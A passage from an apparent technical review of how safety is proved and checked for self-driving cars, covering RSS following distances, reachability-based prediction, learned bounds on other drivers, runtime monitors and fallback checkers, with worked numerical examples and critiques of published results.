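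Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recognise that the formula can be far too cautious and suggest estimating the limit from data instead. Engineers would run the plans for a range of radii and measure how much the pedestrian's path changes between them. This is easy in a simulator, which can repeat a run with the same pedestrian and intentions but a different car, whereas each encounter on a road happens only once. The range must also include small radii, so the car would have to drive the riskier plans before anyone had shown them to be safe.

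Some reactions may have no useful limit. A pedestrian at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a car arriving slightly faster can change his decision. Two seconds later he is almost 3 m from where he would have been, however small the change in speed.

The method also needs a starting radius that is already safe. Engineers can start with 8 m in the air and reduce it, but an initial radius of 8 m around every pedestrian on a city street would usually leave the car unable to move.

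The number of runs is another obstacle. Running twenty episodes of 1,000 runs each means repeating one scene 20,000 times, and a 90% target allows up to 100 failures in each episode.

The quadcopter study used a gain κ of 0.6, but the proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3. This limit is needed because, in the worst case, the distance from the final radius is multiplied by up to 2κ/(1 − κ) in each episode. With κ = 0.6 this factor is 3, so the radius could swing ever more widely. The worst case occurs only when the radius has to grow. While it shrinks, the factor is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75. The quadcopter started from a very large radius, which makes the high gain less of a concern. The safety guarantee can hold with κ above 1/3, but it requires the chosen κ to be a true upper limit, and the paper gives the value of 0.6 without deriving it.

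### What the 2026 follow-up changes

In June 2026, the same group extended the method to errors in the model of the vehicle itself, in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026). A controller that allows for such errors takes the vehicle into new states, where the model may be wrong by a different amount, so the same circular problem arises even without other road users.

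They show with a small example that calibration can even make a safe system unsafe. In the model, a positive command moves a vehicle away from a wall, but in reality it moves the vehicle closer. The original policy always commands −0.3, so the vehicle moves away from the wall and every run is safe. Because the recordings differ greatly from the model's predictions, calibration gives an error margin of about 1.34. A controller that respects this margin tries to stay further from the wall, so it follows the model and gives a strong positive command, which makes the vehicle hit the wall in every run.

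The follow-up no longer requires a safe start. Its guarantee begins with the second episode, whatever happened in the first. This is fine in a simulator, but on a road the first few hundred runs would have no guarantee. The follow-up also covers policies that respond to the current state, whereas the 2025 version covers a fixed sequence of commands. For these policies, the change d is the largest difference between the old and new policies over all the states the vehicle might reach.

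The difference between two versions of a neural network is an open-loop property, and verification tools could bound it if the networks are small. It may be impossible to calculate for a large driving network, and two versions that drive almost identically on most streets may differ greatly in some rare situation.

The proof still needs a limit on how strongly the system responds to a change of policy, and this limit still grows exponentially with the length of the run. For the radius to settle, κ must still be below 1/3. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used a κ of 0.3, which meets this condition. The measured errors stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% when they recalibrated without the extra term and 66.8% when they calibrated only once. As with the quadcopters, none of the three versions had a collision.

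## Which assumptions about other road users are enough for a proof?

Other drivers may brake earlier or later in response to the ego vehicle, but they can't brake harder than their tyres allow. That limit stays the same when a company changes its driving policy, so engineers can use it in a proof without knowing how people react to the new policy. A proof often needs only a few such limits.

Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, give an example with two cars approaching a junction at right angles, each at a distance d from it. The ego vehicle drives at a constant speed v, and the junction is w metres wide. If the other car never drives faster than u, the two can't meet as long as

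(d + w)/v < d/u

The left-hand side is the time the ego vehicle needs to clear the junction, and the right-hand side is the earliest the other car can arrive. (Chen and colleagues print the two speeds the wrong way round.) With d = 50 m, w = 10 m and v = 12 m/s, the ego vehicle is clear after 5 seconds, so the only assumption required about the other car is that it stays below 10 m/s. The proof holds however the other driver speeds up, slows down or hesitates within that limit, so it doesn't require a model of why they do so.

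### The safe distance, term by term

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such limits into driving rules. Its best-known rule gives the distance a car has to keep behind another in the same lane. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the proof. The required distance is

v_ego × ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_ego + a ρ)²/(2 b_ego) − v_lead²/(2 b_lead)

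or zero if this is negative. Here v_ego and v_lead are the speeds of the two cars, ρ is the longest time the ego vehicle takes to respond, and a is the hardest it might accelerate before it does. b_ego is the rate at which it then brakes, and b_lead is the hardest the lead car can brake.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_ego = 4 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². During the response time, the ego vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m plus ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m from accelerating. It is then moving at 21 m/s and needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. The lead car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The required distance is the difference, 40.4 m. If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m, and the required distance rises to 45.4 m.

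The first car-following calculation gave a safe following distance of 35 m for a lead car braking at 8 m/s², but it assumed that the ego vehicle held its speed during the half-second before it reacted. RSS allows any behaviour during that half-second, and the worst case is that the ego vehicle accelerates. This adds 5.4 m, nearly all of it because the vehicle then brakes from 21 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

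The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, and Hasuo's proof shows why that is enough. The ego vehicle brakes more gently than the lead car, so once it is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end.

This step fails if b_ego is larger than b_lead. Suppose engineers assume that the lead car never brakes harder than 2 m/s², while the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² without delay. If the lead car is driving at 10 m/s and the ego vehicle at 20 m/s, both need 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the ego vehicle gains 8.3 m on the lead car before slowing to the same speed, so it would hit the lead car if the initial gap were shorter than that.

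The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions at 20 m/s | Distance to keep |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Lead car can stop dead | 65.4 m |
| Ego vehicle takes 1.5 s to respond | 73.4 m |

The uncertainty about the lead car makes less difference than the ego vehicle's own response time and brakes, which engineers can measure.

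### If every car follows the rules

On a real journey, a car has to get through thousands of braking episodes among drivers who are also keeping their distance from other cars. The argument that no collision ever occurs uses induction over time to show that, at every moment, each car in a lane either has the safe distance to the car ahead or is carrying out a response that it began when the distance was still safe.

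Suppose the claim is true at one moment. A car that still has the safe distance doesn't need to do anything. If the distance has just become too short, the car starts its response from a gap that satisfied the formula, so it can stop without a collision as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s². The car ahead follows the same rules, which require it to brake at 4 m/s² when it gets too close to another road user, and never at more than 8 m/s². It can therefore avoid a collision without exceeding the limit that the car behind relies on. The claim is still true at the next moment, and so on for the whole journey, provided that it was true at the start.

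RSS defines a safe sideways distance for cars in neighbouring lanes in much the same way, from limits on sideways acceleration. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The car then must correct whichever distance became too short last, by braking or by ending its sideways movement.

Engineers derive these limits from five informal principles. According to Hasuo's list, drivers must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must remember that "right of way is given, not taken", must be careful where visibility is poor, and must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. In a proof, engineers may assume that other drivers follow these principles, but they must show that the ego vehicle does too.

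The assumption about other drivers is necessary, because a car with others on all four sides cannot avoid a collision if they all close in. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to driver assistance, claims only that accidents due to driving decisions could disappear if everyone complied. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will always follow the rules exactly. The table illustrates how unrealistic this is, since a person who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would have to keep 73 m, or more than three and a half seconds, behind the next car at 20 m/s.

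Each rule also covers only one kind of scenario. Hasuo notes that proofs take effort even for two cars in one lane, and that a complete set of rules would have to cover a huge number of scenarios. Proving that a complex learned policy always obeys the rules is hard, so engineers often let a simpler controller take over and brake when the policy is about to break a rule.

### Every place another car could be

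A safe-distance rule works for a car directly ahead, but a junction requires predicting where each road user might be in two or three seconds. Matthias Althoff, Markus Koschi, Christian Pek and co-authors developed set-based prediction to do this. According to *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), the method first uses reachability analysis to calculate all the space another car could occupy, then removes the parts that car could reach only by breaking traffic rules.

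Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 4 m/s². After three seconds it could be anywhere from 6.25 m down the road, if it brakes fully and stops, to 48 m, if it accelerates the whole time. If the rules also cap its speed at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), it reaches the cap after one second and gets no further than 40 m. A planner that keeps the ego vehicle out of this stretch will avoid the car whatever its driver does within those limits.

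For a car ahead in the same lane, the near end of this stretch is where the car would stop under full braking. The last term of the RSS formula calculates the same thing, so in this case the two methods rely on the same limit.

The second step must account for how a car reached its position. A car that overtakes illegally and then returns to its lane ends up in a position that is legal in itself. A tool that only removed forbidden positions at each moment could keep this one in the set, although no law-abiding driver could have reached it. *Fully Automated Verification* therefore calculates an enclosure of all legal behaviours over time, and demonstrates this on a road with a no-passing sign.

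*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) uses assumptions specific to highways. It applies the largest and smallest possible inputs to each surrounding car and allows the car only one lane change within the planning horizon. It calculates the set of possible positions only at separate time steps, so it draws a rectangle around each pair of consecutive sets to include the positions in between.

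Set-based prediction can also cover road users that the ego vehicle can't see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that hidden areas may contain a vehicle, whose position and speed could have any value within set intervals. For example, if a wall hides the part of a side street more than 28 m from the crossing point and nobody drives faster than 14 m/s, a hidden car could arrive in as little as two seconds. The ego vehicle must be able to cross before then or stop short of the junction. In simulations of three junctions with blocked views, a planner of this type avoided all collisions and, according to the paper, still moved through traffic fast enough.

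Reachability analysis doesn't depend on how the ego vehicle's policy works. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to decisions by a large language model, to find motions that fit the chosen manoeuvre, obey the traffic rules and avoid every area that other road users are predicted to be able to occupy. The guarantee covers all behaviour of other road users that is consistent with the assumed rules and limits. It doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light, unless the engineers drop the rule that forbids it and accept larger predicted areas.

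### Where do the limits come from?

Some limits on what other road users can do come from physics. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can slow a car at roughly 8 to 10 m/s², and no driver can do much better. Other limits, such as a maximum speed or a maximum of one lane change, are conventions that people can break. Hasuo lists traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications as sources for the values in RSS.

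The standard IEEE 2846 calls for developers to state explicitly what they assume about other road users. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the kinds of foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must place limits on, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but developers choose the numbers. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and keep different distances behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. One might keep 32 m because it assumes the car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², while the other assumes harder braking and keeps 45 m.

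Even physical limits change with the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which examines RSS on real roads, found that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to ensure safety without restricting the car too much. The paper splits the operating conditions into small domains, but the car may still be on a road outside the chosen domain. If it uses its dry-road values on a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it keeps a gap of 40.4 m when it needs 58.8 m.

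The assumed values can also come from recorded driving. Hasuo takes his example values from a study that calibrated RSS on everyday driving: a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the lead car. With both cars at 20 m/s, these values give a safe following distance of 34.1 m. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting other cars' motion, infers maximum acceleration and braking from the past trajectories of the cars around it. It aims to be more realistic and less cautious as a result.

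That may well improve a forecast, but it would be dangerous in a proof, because a driver's past behaviour is little evidence of how hard he can brake. Suppose the cars in a recording never braked harder than 3 m/s² and engineers used this as the lead car's braking limit. In the example at 20 m/s, the lead car would then need 66.7 m to stop, more than the ego vehicle's 65.4 m, and the formula would require no gap. The proof wouldn't apply either, because the lead car's limit would be lower than the ego vehicle's braking rate.

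A proof needs limits that cover everything other road users really do. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) applies set-based prediction to ships and requires the speed and acceleration limits of its simple ship model to be wide enough for the reachable sets to contain the behaviour of real vessels.

### Limits learned from counterexamples

A single limit on other drivers' behaviour for all situations can be looser than necessary. Drivers often accelerate hard on an open road, but much less often when another car is already halfway into their lane. Chen and colleagues developed a method that learns a limit for each situation and focuses on behaviour that would make the policy fail.

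Chen and colleagues' main example is an automated car changing lanes in front of a human driver. At first, the only limit on the human driver is what the car can physically do. A search tool called S-TaLiRo tries behaviours at random, looking for the most damaging ones, and finds runs in which the lane change fails. Chen and colleagues cut these runs into snapshots and label them as negative examples. The positive examples are recordings of real drivers from a database of more than 50 million miles.

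A classifier then separates the two groups with a boundary that must keep every recorded snapshot inside and the failures as far outside as possible. In the next round, the search tool may use only behaviour inside the boundary, and any new failures become negative examples. The process ends when the tool finds no more failures.

In this scenario it is always safer for the driver behind to slow down, so the boundary is an upper limit on his acceleration. The limit depends on the positions of the two cars, their difference in speed and the automated car's heading. With only the physical limit, the tool found a failure in which the human driver accelerated and blocked the lane change. After four rounds it could find no failures. The process took about 30 seconds on average. When Chen and colleagues removed the collision-avoidance constraint from the controller, the tool found a collision, so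 the method does not pass every controller.

The guarantee is an upper bound on how often a new snapshot falls outside the boundary. It uses the same formula as sampled runs with k violations, where k is the number of features in the classifier plus two. With eight features, about 2,410 independent snapshots give a bound of 1% at 99.9% confidence. Chen and colleagues don't give a value for the lane change.

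The bound applies to a single snapshot, so in a lane change with 50 snapshots, the chance that at least one falls outside the boundary could be as high as 50%. Snapshots from the same drive also aren't independent.

The theorem also does not seem to fully apply, because it assumes that the negative examples are fixed in advance. After the first round, they depend on the boundary, which depends on the recordings. Engineers could fix this by using fresh recordings to draw the final boundary. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting the data this way for a related problem, choosing a threshold for their classifier.

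"Verified" here means that a random search found no failure within the boundary, which is weaker than a proof that none exists. To rule out every failure under the learned limits, engineers would have to calculate the reachable set for those limits.

### How often do drivers exceed a limit?

Published figures on how often recorded drivers exceed the limits used in such proofs are hard to find. These figures would turn a conditional claim into a probabilistic one. For example, if the ego vehicle can crash into the car ahead only when that car brakes harder than 8 m/s², then the share of braking episodes that end in such a crash can't be higher than the share in which the lead car exceeds 8 m/s².

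Counting how often drivers brake harder than the assumed limit is much easier than modelling drivers. By the bound from clean runs, about 460,000 independent episodes with no braking above the limit would show, with 99% confidence, that at most one episode in 100,000 exceeds it. The recordings don't have to come from the policy under test, as long as drivers don't brake harder because of who is behind them. This assumption is plausible for a lead car on a highway, but less so for a driver deciding whether to let the ego vehicle merge.

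The count still applies only to traffic similar to what was recorded, and the recorded braking rates must be accurate. An error of 1 m/s² could make the count miss the most important cases.

### A lead car that hits something

A car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than it could by braking. Hasuo's account of RSS excludes such sudden stops. He gives the example of a car hit by a comet and argues that nobody would hold the car behind responsible.

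This settles liability, but the car behind may still crash. If the lead car in the 20 m/s example stops instantly, a car that keeps a 40.4 m gap and brakes at 4 m/s² as the rule prescribes would hit it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

A better reply is that the rule assumes only comfortable braking, and the ego vehicle can usually brake harder. At 8 m/s², it would stop with about 2.5 m to spare, even after accelerating for half a second. But if a slippery road limits braking to 4 m/s², there is no reserve, and the vehicle would need the full 65.4 m in the table.

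### Room to merge

A car changing lanes needs a safe distance both ahead and behind. To merge between two cars at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle needs a gap of about 86 m: 40.4 m ahead, 40.4 m behind and 5 m for its own length. When traffic keeps two seconds apart, the gaps are only 40 m long, so a car that follows the safe-distance rule will wait at the end of the slip road until someone makes room.

Drivers usually make room for a merging car, but a worst-case prediction must include the driver who speeds up instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) therefore predicts where the surrounding cars could go using a smaller set of control inputs than they are physically capable of. The same equations would give the full reachable set if all possible inputs were included. The smaller set of inputs leaves more free road, but the guarantee no longer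 covers a driver who accelerates or brakes harder than assumed.

Some changes give the car more freedom without assuming better behaviour from others. According to Hasuo, one extension of RSS lets the car swerve as well as brake, which makes the required distance much shorter. He also suggests different limits for cities and highways, and rules that account for turn signals, since other drivers' duties change once a car has signalled. For hidden road users, *Tackling Occlusions* proposes keeping track of the hidden area. If the ego vehicle has just seen that a side street was empty, another car can't be close to the junction a moment later.

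But some caution is unavoidable. If two drivers behave identically until the ego vehicle commits to a maneuver, and then one brakes while the other accelerates, a planner that must be safe with both has to wait.

### What the car has to see

The RSS formula uses the real positions and speeds of the cars, but the ego vehicle has only measurements. If its sensors measure the lead car's speed as 21 m/s when it is actually 20 m/s, the formula gives a required distance of 37.8 m, which is 2.6 m too short.

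Engineers can compensate for errors of known size by using the worst values that fit the measurements. If the measured speed of the lead car may be off by 1 m/s and the measured gap by 0.5 m, the car behind has to assume a lead speed of 19 m/s and keep a measured gap of 43.3 m. Hasuo cites work that makes RSS rules tolerate perception errors more generally.

If the network that interprets the camera images misses a car altogether, there is no distance to compare with the RSS formula. Hasuo mentions using the network's own confidence scores and looking for contradictions between sensors to reduce such errors, but neither method gives a firm limit on what the network may miss. Every RSS proof about a real car therefore depends on assumptions about perception as well as about other drivers.

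RSS avoids one source of error because it doesn't rely on predicting what the lead car will probably do. The Cruise car that hit a bus in San Francisco had inferred that the bus's hidden front section was still moving. A rule that used the measured speed of the rear section and assumed hard braking might have slowed the car earlier.

### Blame and safety

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if it didn't respond properly when the situation became dangerous. *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses the RSS rules to sort simulated crashes by who caused them. Hasuo also thinks the rules could help manufacturers, who currently can't tell how far their liability extends.

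Zhao and colleagues compared formal methods with simulation and road tests. They found that formal methods are well suited to tracing liability, but gave them the lowest score for how realistic their models are.

A car can be blameless in a crash it could have avoided. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car are both travelling at 20 m/s when the other car cuts in 15 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The other driver is responsible for any collision because he cut in recklessly. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 11 m/s. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay, it stops 5 m behind the other car.

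The gentler braking is still not acceptable under RSS, because the last of its five principles requires a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. But the safety theorem doesn't cover this situation, because the distance was already too short when the other car arrived. Engineers have to establish separately whether the policy, or whatever takes over from it, brakes hard enough.

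The same problem arises in law. Since 2021, German law has required automated cars to have an accident prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a system has to distinguish avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones early enough to act, and that if it classifies a collision as unavoidable too soon, the car would prepare for an impact it could have prevented.

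## Can the car check the assumptions while it drives, and what does it do when they fail?

If a proof assumes that other drivers never brake harder than 8 m/s², it stops applying when one of them brakes at 10. Engineers can't prevent that, but the car can watch for it and respond. This helps only if the car notices in time and can still manoeuvre safely.

### An assumption the car can monitor

Seshia and colleagues search for the weakest assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that a car can monitor, an approach they call introspective environment modelling. If safety means keeping a minimum distance from every object, the assumptions might concern traffic lights, the speeds of nearby vehicles or their drivers' apparent intentions. When there is a human operator, the assumptions should also be simple enough that the car can use them to explain why it may not be able to stay safe.

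These aims conflict even in car following. Suppose the two cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle reacts after half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s². The weakest assumption that rules out a collision is that the lead car always stays ahead of the ego vehicle. This allows all harmless behaviour, but it only restates the safety property, and the ego vehicle can't detect that it is false until the collision. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may have to settle for a stronger assumption. A limit on the lead car's braking is stronger because it also excludes some harmless behaviour, such as braking very hard for a tenth of a second, but the ego vehicle can measure whether the lead car stays within it.

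The limit can depend on the gap. The ego vehicle needs 60 m to stop, so with a gap of d metres it is safe as long as the lead car's braking rate stays below

20²/(2 × (60 − d))

The limit is 6.7 m/s² at 30 m, 9.1 m/s² at 38 m, and 13.3 m/s² at 45 m, which is more than ordinary tyres can achieve. A monitor that uses this formula raises fewer alarms at long gaps than one with a fixed limit of 8 m/s².

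*Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) presents software that searches for conditions on a system's inputs that guarantee a required output. It tries short formulas first because they are easier for people to understand. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) tested monitoring on a simulated service robot, which checked as it moved whether the assumptions in its proof still held.

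The ego vehicle can detect that the lead car has exceeded its assumed braking limit only after the lead car has begun to brake. Suppose the gap is 38 m and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s². If the ego vehicle keeps braking at 4 m/s², it hits the lead car at 4 m/s. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it avoids the collision as long as it switches to full braking within 3.5 seconds of starting to brake. Even a slow monitor is good enough here, because the proof relied on only half of the ego vehicle's braking power.

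Now suppose the engineers had relied on full braking in the proof so that the car could follow more closely. If neither car brakes harder than 8 m/s², a gap of 12 m is safe with 2 m to spare. But if the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at about 7 m/s. The monitor may detect the violation within a fraction of a second, but that doesn't help, because the car was going to brake as hard as it could anyway.

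The car can detect other violations earlier. The proof for the learned cruise controller assumed that highway traffic never drops below 22 m/s. A car travelling at 33 m/s needs 136 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s². Its radar detects a stationary queue at 150 m, so it has about 0.4 seconds to react. A car can also detect a wet road before anyone brakes.

### A check on every plan

The car can also check each plan the learned policy proposes, using a separate checker that tests the plan against the assumed limits on other road users. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes reachability analysis as one way to do this. If the plan fails the test, the car carries out a fallback, such as braking to a stop.

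A safety proof requires more than showing that the next few metres are clear. In fail-safe motion planning (Pek et al., 2020), the car may follow the next part of a plan only if the checker has found a safe fallback that starts where that part ends.

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 m/s and checks its plan every half-second. It can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop. When it is 20 m from the stop line, following the plan for another half-second leaves 15 m, which is enough to stop. At 15 m, another half-second would leave only 10 m, which is too short. The checker must now show that the car can clear the junction before anyone else could get there. If it can't, the car brakes immediately and stops 2.5 m before the line.

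The proof is by induction. The car starts with a safe fallback, for example because it is parked. At each step it either finds a new fallback before giving up the old one, or carries out the old one. It therefore always has a safe fallback, as long as the other road users stay within the assumed limits, the sensors detect them, the checker finishes in time, the car follows its planned path closely enough, and it is safe to end up stationary.

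This proof does not depend on the network, so the network can have any number of weights and the company can retrain it without redoing the proof. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presents this approach as a way to handle frequent software updates, and demonstrates it with a "Supervisor" that checks the motion planner of a self-driving race car. But if the network often proposes plans that fail the check, the car will spend much of its time braking.

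The checker also has to be fast. Pek and co-authors used approximate reachable sets, built from smaller sets prepared in advance, which let the car replan in real time. But Fan, He and colleagues (2025) say in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* that such sets often overestimate the risk, sometimes so much that no path seems safe.

Fan, He and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the reachable sets that a conventional tool would calculate. This is faster, but the predicted set may leave out states that the car could reach, and the proof depends on an outer approximation, which includes them all. With a learned checker, engineers again have a network to verify, although its task is much narrower than driving.

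### SafetyNet in San Francisco

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, tested a learned planner with a rule-based fallback on public roads (*SafetyNet*, 2021). They trained the planner by imitation on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. Its input was a list of the road users, lanes and traffic lights that the car had detected, rather than camera images.

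The checker applied three groups of tests. It compared the plan's acceleration, steering and jerk with the car's limits. It rejected plans that ran a red light or stop sign, ignored the right of way or left the road. It also checked whether the plan overlapped with the predicted positions of other road users or left gaps that were too short.

When a plan failed, the software generated simple alternatives that followed the lane. Some held the car's speed, some kept a distance from the car ahead, and some were emergency stops. The software put these through the same tests, and the car carried out the one that passed and was closest to the original plan.

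Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without the fallback in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving. The other road users kept to their recorded paths but could adjust their speed to avoid a collision.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
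| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback prevented 95% of collisions but made the car more hesitant. The network had taken corners too tightly. It had also come too close to large vehicles such as buses, apparently because it treated all vehicles as similar in size.

The fallback did not guarantee safety, although Vitelli and colleagues describe it as doing so. There was a collision every 217 miles, counting any approach within 5 cm of an obstacle or the road's edge as a collision. The collision test used one forecast of where other road users would go, whereas fail-safe planning considers everywhere they could go. In one failure, the checker had approved a plan that took the car close to the centre line. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance from it.

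The car drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. By the bound from clean runs, 150 miles without a collision would show only that the collision rate is below 20 per 1,000 miles, a limit more than four times the simulated rate.

In simulation, the fallback kept collisions low even when the network had learned from less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues concluded that developers could safely deploy such immature planners, but that seems too optimistic because the simulator replayed what the car's perception system had detected. If the system had missed a pedestrian, the simulation would not include that pedestrian either. A weak planner depends more on the checker, and this test could not reveal which objects the checker misses.

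### What Waymo checks on board

Waymo's driverless cars now use a similar arrangement. A generative model proposes trajectories, and a separate onboard layer validates them, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The model also produces an explicit list of objects and a description of the road layout, which make this validation possible. A network that outputs only steering commands gives a checker much less information.

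One safeguard is a layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo (August 2026) called this layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. According to *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?*, an article on the Italian news site Virgilio, it can intervene when a trajectory exceeds certain limits.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that purely end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet the company's "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems, though these companies may also check the plans on board. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) found that developers often limit learned planners in the field to higher-level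 decisions, such as which manoeuvre to make, and leave the detailed motion to conventional methods.

However, Waymo's checker does not seem to carry out a formal proof on board. Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The checker may be very reliable, but engineers would have to establish that from tests. The 2025 post doesn't give its error rates or state what it assumes about other drivers. Waymo's crash record can't provide this information, because it covers the driving model and the checker together.

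### Predicting danger from camera images

The checks described so far need a list of objects and their positions. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a monitor designed to work without one. It uses the last few camera images to estimate the probability that the car will be safe a given number of steps later. It needs neither the car's equations of motion nor access to the policy's internals.

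Mao and colleagues compared eight versions of the safety predictor. Some judge safety directly from the images. Others compress the images, forecast how the scene will develop, and judge whether the forecast is safe. For a simulated racing car, they used 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing. They counted the car as safe if it was on the track. They also tested a small real car, which had to stay in its lane.

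The most dangerous error is to call an unsafe case safe. For the racing car, the eight versions made this error in 17% to 29% of unsafe cases when predicting 60 steps ahead, and in 34% to 54% at 180 steps. At 180 steps, the versions with an explicit forecast made it in about 35% of unsafe cases, and the direct versions in 43% to 54%. Prediction was no easier for the small real car, with error rates of 25% to 41% at 30 steps.

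Much of the difficulty comes from judging whether forecast images show a safe scene. One evaluator misclassified only 0.4% of unsafe scenes as safe on real images from the racing simulator, but 53% on forecast images that differed strongly from its training data. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adapting the evaluator to each new image. They ran it on several altered copies of the image and adjusted its weights to make its classifications of the copies agree.

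They argue that the monitor should report a probability rather than a verdict. To measure the error in these probabilities, they divided the validation cases into groups, repeatedly drew new samples from each group, and compared the average predicted probability with the share of cases that were really safe. The resulting error margin averaged 0.09 for the racing car and contained the true error in about 96% of cases on test data.

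The theorem behind the margin covers only further samples from the same groups, so the 96% on test data is better evidence that the margin holds for new drives. The theorem also applies to averages over many cases, not to the car's current situation. A margin of 0.09 is far too wide for traffic, because the monitor can't distinguish a 95% chance of staying safe from a 99.9999% chance. The monitor could still warn of obvious trouble, such as a car heading for the edge of the track.

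The safety label describes only step 60, so a car that leaves the track and returns before then still counts as safe. Safety depended only on the car's position on the track or in its lane, so no other road users affected the results.

### Certifying the policy and its filter together

If engineers can't prove that the checker and the fallback are correct, they can treat the combination as a black box and sample its behaviour. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai did this in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) for a simulated car that overtakes another while a third comes towards it.

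Their basic controller simply drives down the road and ignores the other two cars. A second, learned policy tries to stay safe, and with it comes a learned function V(x), which estimates the smallest safety margin the car would have if the safe policy took over in state x. A negative margin means a collision or leaving the road. The car switches to the safe policy when

V(next state) − q ≤ 0

where q is a correction for overestimates. Tabbara and colleagues calculated q by conformal prediction from 10,000 states, with α = 0.06.

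They trained five such filters that differed only in their random starting weights, then combined them into an ensemble. The ensemble switches only when all five filters predict danger, and it then uses the safe policy of the filter that predicts the least danger. Each controller in the table made 50 runs.

| Controller | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Basic controller alone | 23 |
| Each of the five filters | 4, 11, 1, 2 and 3 |
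| Ensemble, new choice of filter at every step | 2 |
| Ensemble, same filter until the danger has passed | 3 |

The ensemble did about as well as the best single filters, and engineers don't have to know in advance which of the five is the bad one. But a difference of one or two runs in 50 is not meaningful. The correction q also gives less protection in the ensemble, because the ensemble uses the most optimistic of the five estimates. Each filter overestimates safety by more than its q in up to 6% of cases, so the chance that at least one of the five does so could be as high as 30%.

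The filter with the largest correction had by far the most violations. It switched to its safe policy early, often when the other cars were still far away, but that policy had trained mostly on states where danger was close. Tabbara and colleagues think the safe policy behaved unpredictably in these unfamiliar states. A more cautious threshold can therefore make the car less safe if the safe policy is also learned.

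The threshold also changes which states the car visits, so the 10,000 calibration states no longer represent them. Pedestrians who react to a new policy create the same circular problem. Tabbara and colleagues deal with it by running the finished combination from new random starting positions and counting the violations. Their result is equivalent to the formula for k violations in sampled runs, so two violations in 50 runs give an upper bound of about 12% on the probability of a violation, at 95% confidence.

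The certificate therefore comes entirely from the final count and would be just as valid for any other filter. It applies only to traffic like that in the simulation, where the other two cars drive straight at constant speed whatever the ego vehicle does.

### False alarms and dangerous stops
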